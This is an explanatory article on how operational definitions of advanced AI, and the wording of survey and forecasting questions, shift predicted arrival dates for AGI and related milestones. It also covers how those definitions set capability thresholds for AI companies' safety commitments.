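# How definitions of advanced AI change forecasts and safety thresholds

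## What an operational definition of advanced AI contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about when it will arrive, partly because they disagree about what would count as AGI. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades, and it determines when some of AI companies' safety commitments take effect.

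Two forecasts from 2026 give dates about two decades apart, but for different milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel expected AGI in 2050. A few months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave their medians for a milestone they call the Automated Coder as January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029. The panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An Automated Coder is AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and it could exist for years before any AI met the panel's definition of AGI. The panel's own forecasts have a similar gap between coding ability and AGI, since its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour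 software tasks with 80% success by 2030.

A second common term, transformative AI, is defined by its effects on the world rather than by comparison with people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2016 essay by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Whether a system qualifies then depends partly on things outside it, such as how quickly firms adopt it.

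Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This description can't be checked as it stands, because it doesn't specify which humans or how much work counts as "most". An operational definition fills such gaps with conditions that someone could check, such as a score, a cost limit or a share of tasks. The bar is the level that a measured quantity has to reach.

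Loose definitions of AGI did little harm while AGI was far off. An online essay, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, compares the term to a plan to go to New York, which doesn't help someone already in Times Square. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, from the same month, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, dates AGI to the first large language models because they were general, even if barely articulate. The AI researcher Joscha Bach still doesn't call current models AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text.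 The two could agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about whether they are AGI, because they define the term differently.

### The settings

Every definition of advanced AI fixes at least nine settings, whether or not its author writes them down. The two definitions from the opening forecasts are below, marked "open" wherever the wording leaves a setting to the reader.

| Setting | The panel's AGI | Automated Coder |
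|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Economically useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation | Software engineering at a leading AI company |
| Physical work | Out | Out |
| Human comparator | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | The company's own engineers |
| Average or every task | At least 90% of tasks in each occupation | Open: enough to be worth more than the engineers |
| Success rate | Open | Open |
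| Cost limit | Up to five times equivalent human labour | Open |
| Learning allowed | Open | Open |
| Feasibility or adoption | On the market, though not necessarily in wide use | The company would prefer it, though nobody need lose a job |
| Judge | A majority of the panel | The company, in a hypothetical choice |

The open cells matter as much as the others, because whoever applies the definition has to fill them in. One example is the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) includes a forecast for the end of 2026 about software tasks that need few new ideas and are easy to check. It forecasts that AI will complete tasks that would take people years or even decades at 50% reliability, but more like hours or days at 90%.

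Common definitions of AGI used to include physical work. According to Scientific American, they dropped it once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, which left roughly the tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A forecaster who includes physical work again has to predict when robots will be capable enough, as well as when AI will be able to do the computer tasks.

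A definition can compare AI with a typical worker, a 90th-percentile professional or the best person alive. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) uses the last of these, requiring a system to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A definition can also set either an average score across occupations or a minimum score for each one. A system that is excellent at law but very poor at bookkeeping may reach the required average, but it would fail a test that requires competence in every occupation.

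Of the settings in a definition, authors most often leave out learning. A definition may cover only what a system can do when tested, or it may include how fast the system picks up a job it has never seen, as a new employee would. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, grades AI separately on performance, generality and autonomy, so a system can score high on one and low on another.

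A capability can exist decades before it is widely adopted. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when ordinary products use it and when it measurably affects society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adopters. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag may be shorter for AI. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

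The choice of definition can change the verdict on whether a system counts as advanced AI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on the full profile of human mental abilities or on the efficiency of learning, and economic definitions could not be applied because evidence on whether AI replaces labour was missing. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. Aguilera Briones also proposes treating the judge as part of the definition, since a company that profits from a positive verdict is poorly placed to certify it. The panel's question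 has a different weakness, because it depends on agreement among a majority of experts, which may take a while to reach.

### What a median date means

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. Its median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, but the median alone gives little information about how the probability is distributed around it. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. The same forecast put a 10% chance on June 2027 or earlier, about two and a half years before the median, and left 10% for dates after October 2070, about forty years after it.

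The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues built the detailed scenario in *AI 2027* (2025) around 2027 because it was their modal year, and afterwards added a note saying that their medians were somewhat later.

The panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that condition, the panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone with exactly these views would not reach an overall 50% chance until around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. For surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends shading the middle half of the individual answers around the combined curve.

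### How far a higher bar moves the date

Suppose that a measured ability stands at A today and doubles every d months. It reaches a bar B after d × log₂(B/A) months. Raise the bar by a factor k and the wait becomes d × log₂(kB/A), so the delay is

delay = d × log₂(k)

Today's level has dropped out. The delay depends only on the pace and on the ratio between the two bars.

Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and this length doubles every six months. One definition of "advanced" requires 16-hour tasks, and another requires 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work. The system would meet the first definition after three doublings, or 18 months. The second requires tasks 32 times longer, which would take five more doublings, or another 30 months. The gap between the definitions would be 15 months if the task length doubled every three months,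 and five years if it doubled every year.

People who expect fast progress tend to care less about definitions because they expect different milestones to arrive close together. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which covers nearly all cognitive work, would arrive before 2028. On this forecast, both milestones might arrive in the same year, even though the first covers only one field.

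A plateau has the opposite effect. If task length in the invented example levelled off at 100 hours, the system would pass the first bar but never reach the second, so the gap between them could not be measured in years. Forecasters therefore have to make an assumption about plateaus. In the full model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve. The modellers set its ceiling high enough for AI to take over every task eventually, because they think it unrealistic that some tasks would always need humans. Sarma and colleagues consider a long stagnation plausible, whether from a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit or regulation.

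The formula works only when both definitions measure the same quantity. The panel put twenty years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI. Even at one doubling a year, task length would grow by a factor of about a million in that time, so a higher bar alone cannot explain the gap. The experts must also have expected progress to slow, other abilities to lag behind software, or agreement about AGI to come late.

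### Four reasons why forecasts differ

Two forecasters can give different dates because they use different definitions, were asked the question differently, measure today's level differently, or disagree about the pace. A simple model from Lifland and colleagues lets us compare the sizes of three of these effects. It tracks uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work (2x means the work goes twice as fast), and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were 2x uplift in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20x uplift at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

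If the inputs are changed one at a time, using the 32x bar from the group's fuller model delays the date by about three and a half months. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, brings it forward by about six months. The weakest input is today's uplift. Kokotajlo took 1.04x as something like a lower bound, from a study by the evaluation group METR, which thought its own figures too low, while one survey of Anthropic's employees averaged 4x. The model puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in spring 2030 with the first number and in autumn 2027 with the second. In this case, uncertainty about today's uplift moves the date nine times as far as changing the bar does.

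That model leaves out the wording of the question, which can matter more than anything in the model. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed can shift survey estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Unstated conditions cause similar problems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in August that they had never settled whether they were forecasting the real world or one in which nobody deliberately slows AI down. They have since chosen the world without a deliberate slowdown.

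Published revisions usually mix these causes. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The forecasters had new measurements from METR, and Kokotajlo now assumed a doubling time of 4 months where the earlier figure was 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the length of task that an Automated Coder must complete, at 80% success, from three years to one. The milestone kept its definition, but its translation into a measurable bar became three times easier. On a plain exponential that step alone is worth log₂(3) × 4, or about six months, a third of the whole shift. (The group's model isn't a plain exponential, so this is only a rough split.)

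Some disagreement remains after all such corrections. TED-AI has a stricter comparator than the panel's AGI and covers at least as large a share of cognitive work, so it ought to come later. But Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's medians imply only about 20% for the easier target by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier and without the assumption of no slowdown, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is moving. Even two forecasters who share a definition and a model can end up years apart. When one author at the AI Futures Project explained why their date for the Automated Coder differed from Kokotajlo's, they said "vibes" accounted for the largest part of what their model leaves out.

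### Definitions as triggers

Capability thresholds use operational definitions to set safety requirements. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such policies. Sarma and colleagues note that the triggers are particular dangerous capabilities rather than general intelligence, because a system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology well before it was general. They suggest that governments also set triggers for rethinking their plans, for example when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when more than half of AI research is automated.

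Writing such a rule doesn't require forecasting a date, but the nine settings still matter. The delay formula now works in reverse, giving the threshold from the time needed to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the dangerous ability doubles every four months. Work has to start three doublings early, so the threshold should be one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to two months, a company that keeps the same threshold will have only six months to build the safeguard.

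## How question wording moves dates in surveys and prediction markets

Question wording is the easiest to measure of the reasons why forecasts differ. A researcher can randomly split one group in half and give each half a different version of a question. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, builds such splits into its questionnaires. The dates it publishes also reach a wide audience. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

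### Tasks and occupations

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and, after a pilot, offered everyone $50. They received replies from 2,778 people (15%). Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers.

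The project words its main question in two ways. One version is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached once someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both versions, the project asks respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI version and 774 the FAOL version.

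Respondents also differed in the kind of number they had to give. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the number of years until the milestone became that likely, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each. This is the fixed-years framing. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves across people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for a 50% chance:

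| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2023 survey, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's launch. The 13-year shift still looks like a real change of opinion, because AI Impacts used both framings in both rounds, and the shift among respondents who named years was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001). The 2023 round added four venues, but respondents from them answered much like those from the original two.

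The same survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace forward gave a median of 19 years to cover the rest, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL from the direct questions.

Such effects can be far larger when the probabilities are tiny. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw lightning strikes and other rare events as examples. That is a 750,000-fold difference. Forecasts of AGI seldom involve numbers that small, so wording shifts them by decades rather than orders of magnitude.

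### How much of the 69-year gap is definition

Read literally, HLMI and FAOL are almost the same milestone. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers should be able to do every occupation. Fitting the tasks together may be additional work, but human workers do that too, so "every task" ought to include it. FAOL could even come earlier, because it requires only that someone could build the machines. Based on the definitions alone, the forecast dates for the two should therefore be about the same.

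Random assignment rules out more cautious people having tended to get the FAOL version, so the cause must be what respondents read or how they read it. Grace and colleagues don't know what it is, but they point to two differences between the blocks of questions.

One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI version told people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. People answering about FAOL had to allow for wars and collapses. Based on a rough calculation, this probably explains only a small part of the gap between the forecasts. The 2023 answers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. If both groups had the same expectations for an undisrupted world, and a major disruption would rule out full automation by 2051, then the chance of no disruption would have to be at most 40% (20% divided by 50%). AI researchers would need to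 think a major disruption at least 60% likely within 28 years, which seems far too high.

The other difference looks more important. Before people dated FAOL, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind. People with the HLMI version got no such prompt and may have pictured a system that is good at most tasks, even though "every task" includes the hardest one. The FAOL group may have taken "all" more seriously, in which case its later date is the better answer to both questions. Or one vivid example may have made the whole milestone seem more remote than it is.

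A survey could separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the lead-in by asking some people about HLMI after the list of occupations and others about FAOL without it. AI Impacts' published comparison always changes both together, so it can't show which of the two dates people would settle on after more thought.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the entire gap to framing. But they describe HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That standard is much easier to meet than AI Impacts' standard of doing every task better and more cheaply, and if AI Impacts had used it, a gap of some decades would have been quite reasonable. The framing explanation therefore fits the wording AI Impacts used better than the wording Sarma and colleagues quote.

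Some people reject the inference from tasks to occupations. One member of the team behind the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel thinks it is open to reasonable dispute. A respondent might think of a task as short and self-contained, such as translating a page, and of an occupation as years of judgement and responsibility. If so, the two groups had different milestones in mind, even though the text gave them little reason to. The best estimate is that nearly all of the 69-year gap comes from framing, if framing includes what words like "task" bring to mind.

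### Combining the two answers

The figure of 69 years also applies only to the 50% point. The 10% dates in 2023 were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, just ten years apart. A reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski for AI Impacts supplies more of the curve, along with a combined estimate that treats tasks and occupations as two ways of asking about one event:

| Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Adamczewski's combined estimate |
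|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculated curve gives 2110 for FAOL, while the published paper gives 2116. The gap between HLMI and FAOL grows from 20 years at the 20% point to more than 700 years at the 80% point.

The combined estimate reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the curves it combines, because Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probabilities for each year, while the original analysis took the mean. For the years 2080 and 2100, opinion on FAOL falls into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The sizeable minority near zero keeps the mean well below 100%, but the median can still get close to 100% because it depends only on the person in the middle. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median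 is, although the choice of median has a large effect on the numbers. So 2073 is better read as one defensible summary than as a correction of 2047.

The gap is already there in the raw answers, before any of this processing. Among people who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Nobody averages the years directly because a few respondents named such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

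Adamczewski also found that the HLMI result has had far more publicity than the FAOL result. People who quote "2047" as the view of AI researchers are usually quoting the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. The single year also hides the disagreement among researchers. For the chance of automation by 2048, the middle half of the combined responses ranged from 1% to 60%.

### The expert panel's AGI question

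In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. It also asked what year they expected this to happen, if it did. As before, AGI had to beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost.

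Several of these clauses make the target easier than HLMI, which covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI does not have to do the hardest tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and its cost limit allows systems that cost more than human workers. Other clauses make the target harder, because the system has to be on the market and is compared with a very good professional, whereas HLMI specifies only "human workers". But machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would meet nearly all of LEAP's conditions, so one would expect LEAP's date to be earlier.

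LEAP's median date is 2050, later than the 2047 date AI researchers gave for HLMI two and a half years before. LEAP also surveys economists and policy researchers, and its institute reports the median answer, while AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves. The vote may also affect the date.

Because the test is a vote, panellists have to forecast their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology. If a system met every other condition in 2035 and the panel took five years to be persuaded, the right answer would be 2040. The vote could also come too early, because nobody is likely to measure a system against 90% of the tasks in every desk job, and panellists may go by general impression and agree before the system reaches that threshold. The published numbers don't show whether members expected the vote to come early or late.

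The year 2050 also assumes that agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives the overall ones:

| Year | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A straight line between 2050 and 2065 reaches an overall chance of 50% at about 2057.

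The 2057 figure is only illustrative, because probability need not build up evenly between 2050 and 2065. More importantly, the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers and may belong to different people. In a panel of three, for example, Ana might give an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a conditional median of 2080, Ben 95% and 2050, and Chloe 40% and 2040. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. But Ben reaches an overall 50% soon after 2050, Ana some time after 2080, and Chloe not at all before 2100. Ana's date is the middle one, so the panel's median overall date is after 2080 rather than 2057. Finding LEAP's overall median would require the individual answers.

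The institute's article gives a second definition in a footnote to the phrase "AGI timelines", where the target is the first year in which an AI product on the market does better than the best humans at nearly all non-physical work. This definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it replaces the 90th-percentile professional with the best human. It is easier to meet in three others, because it omits the cost limit, the vote and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. Anyone who combined the footnote's definition with the main text's date would be applying 2050 to a different event from the one in the fuller question.

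### The dispute over scenarios for 2030

An earlier LEAP question, from summer 2025, caused a public argument. The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would pick each scenario as the best match for reality.

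The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's first report, published in November 2025, presented this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The two are equivalent only for a panellist who expects the vote to be unanimous. A panellist who sees a 23% chance that everyone picks the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does, answers 23%. But a panellist who feels certain that 23% of colleagues will pick it also answers 23%, while giving it almost no chance of winning the vote.

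One of the report's authors defended the original reading. Researchers have studied using a group's later judgement to settle questions that have no objective answer, and the method lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on such questions. But the institute changed its text in early December. An update to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's online announcement, records that both it and the report now give the result as a share of panellists, and credits a pseudonymous critic, titotal, with a large part in the change. The correction removed a claim about probability that the question could not support and left the forecasts unchanged.

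The critics also objected that the lowest scenario left no answer for people who expected even less progress. Even under "slow progress", AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. The author replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The second point weakens the question, because if readers can't agree whether a paragraph describes the present or a world five years away, identical answers may reflect very different expectations. The label "slow" may also have affected people's sense of what ordinary progress looks like, though nobody has tested this by running the question with other labels.

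### What the Metaculus questions require

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts of events from members of the public. Its questions specify in advance what will count, as a prediction market's contracts do, though it isn't strictly a prediction market because nobody buys or sells anything. Two of its long-running questions ask when AGI will arrive, one for "weakly general" AI and the other with stricter conditions. Both require a single system to pass every test.

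| Clause | "Weakly general" AI | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-chat contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
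| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level coding problems right at the first attempt |
| Learning | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The stricter question is harder in most rows, but passing it doesn't guarantee passing the easier one. It sets no limit on how much practice a system may have, so a machine could assemble the car, pass the exams and still fail the weakly general test because it learned the video game too slowly. The stricter question's date could therefore come first, though most people would assume it must come later.

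The requirement that an AI assemble a model car has the largest effect on what people are forecasting, because it includes physical work. A forecaster who expected AI to master every desk job by 2028 could, without contradiction, give a much later year for a question with this requirement.

Adding requirements to a forecasting question can delay the predicted date even when each requirement is easy. Suppose that each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by a certain year. If the tests are independent, the chance that AI passes all four by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If AI will pass either all of them or none, the chance stays at 80%. Progress in AI tends to improve many abilities at once, which moves the chance towards 80%, but game-playing and robotics tests have less in common with written exams than written exams have with each other.

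A question's minor conditions can matter more than its main tests. The SAT clause allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, presumably to prevent memorising, but a model trained on much of the public web has almost certainly seen more. A strict judge could refuse to count such a model however well it scored, while a lenient judge would overlook the clause. Forecasters therefore have to predict how strict the judge will be as well as how well models will do at mathematics, much as LEAP's members have to predict a vote.

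A later Metaculus question tried to avoid such problems by keeping only the Turing test and defining it in detail. The conversation lasts at least two hours, and the judges and human participants all have an expert understanding of how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants (one person out of five, for example). The expert judges make the test demanding, but the pass mark is quite forgiving, so a reader who noticed only one of these features would misjudge how hard the test is to pass. The question also uses the date when a credible account of the test is published, so an AI able to pass would not count until someone had run the test and published the result.

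### Clear questions that forecasters still got wrong

Better wording would remove much of this confusion, but it wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts accurate. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran another survey, released in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median estimate was about 2054, roughly 29 years after the survey, as Todd (2026) notes in a review of recent forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

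No plausible redefinition accounts for that 27-year difference, although "solve a famous open problem" leaves a little room for argument over how much human help is allowed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, on LEAP's looser version of the question, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. Even with assistance included, the panel thought it fairly likely that the event was more than 14 years away. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel and had published a case for AGI by 2030, put the chance at only 7% by December 2027.

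A single surprise proves little, since a forecast with a median of 2054 should leave some probability for 2026. But other clearly scored events also came early. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel was less optimistic. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above average, and AI reached 53% a year before that date. The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would become able to complete longer software tasks.

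Todd traces the early errors to two habits of thought. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so many forecasts, including Todd's own, fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has just risen from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than from 10% to 12%. Both mistakes were about the pace of progress and would have skewed the forecasts just as much under any definition of AGI.

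The errors haven't always been in this direction. Researchers in the 2022 and 2023 rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The big errors were in mathematics and programming, where a system can practise on problems with checkable answers. HLMI also covers surgery and house wiring, so the 2047 date could still be too early, even though AI systems did the mathematics decades earlier than forecast.

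## Task breadth: how many abilities must reach human level

AI's early results in mathematics and programming bring AGI closer only if the definition of AGI gives those abilities much weight. Their weight depends on how many other abilities the definition covers and how it combines them. If the definition averages across abilities, great skill in mathematics can make up for a poor memory, but if every ability has to reach human level, AGI arrives only when the last one does.

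### Every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed perhaps the broadest definition so far, a measure they called universal intelligence. (Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) It rates an agent, meaning anything that acts and receives observations and rewards, by how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

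The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter took this weighting from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The weighting also keeps the total finite, even though there are infinitely many environments.

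Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment, and no general method can do that. A shorter candidate might run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program will stop. Researchers can still build tests based on the same idea. The AGI Society lists one by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which puts an agent through a series of generated environments and adjusts to the agent's level and speed.

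Even a perfect estimate wouldn't give a date for AGI, because the scale has no mark for human level. The delay formula needs at least two bars to compare, and universal intelligence has none. Researchers could set one by testing people, but it would have little to do with human work. Simulating a law office would presumably take an enormously long program, so skill at legal work would barely affect the score.

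### Performance and generality on separate scales

Legg also co-authored the Google DeepMind framework by Morris and colleagues, often called Levels of AGI. It replaces the single score with two ratings, one for how well a system performs compared with people and one for whether it does so on one kind of task or on a wide range of non-physical ones. The examples below are from 2023.

| Level | Human comparator | Narrow example | General example |
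|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Smart speakers | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

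In this framework, ChatGPT already counted as the lowest level of AGI in 2023. Aguilera Briones notes that the "Competent AGI" level matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that, on evidence up to 2025, no public system had reached it.

Separating the two scales clears up some arguments but doesn't settle how many tasks a system must master. A general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count, what share of them is enough, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required. Those choices can change a forecast date more than moving from one level to the next does.

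### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people batteries of tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. The framework has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

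| Domain | Examples | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list in one's head | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
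| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising and drawing things | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models. The battery is a list of described tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

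The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A definition that gives more weight to what people learn at school makes language models look much closer to AGI. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 74. If those three domains counted for only 5 points each, the total would be about 49.

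Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score "could be misleading". A system could score 90 with zero for long-term memory storage, and a kind of amnesia would then severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

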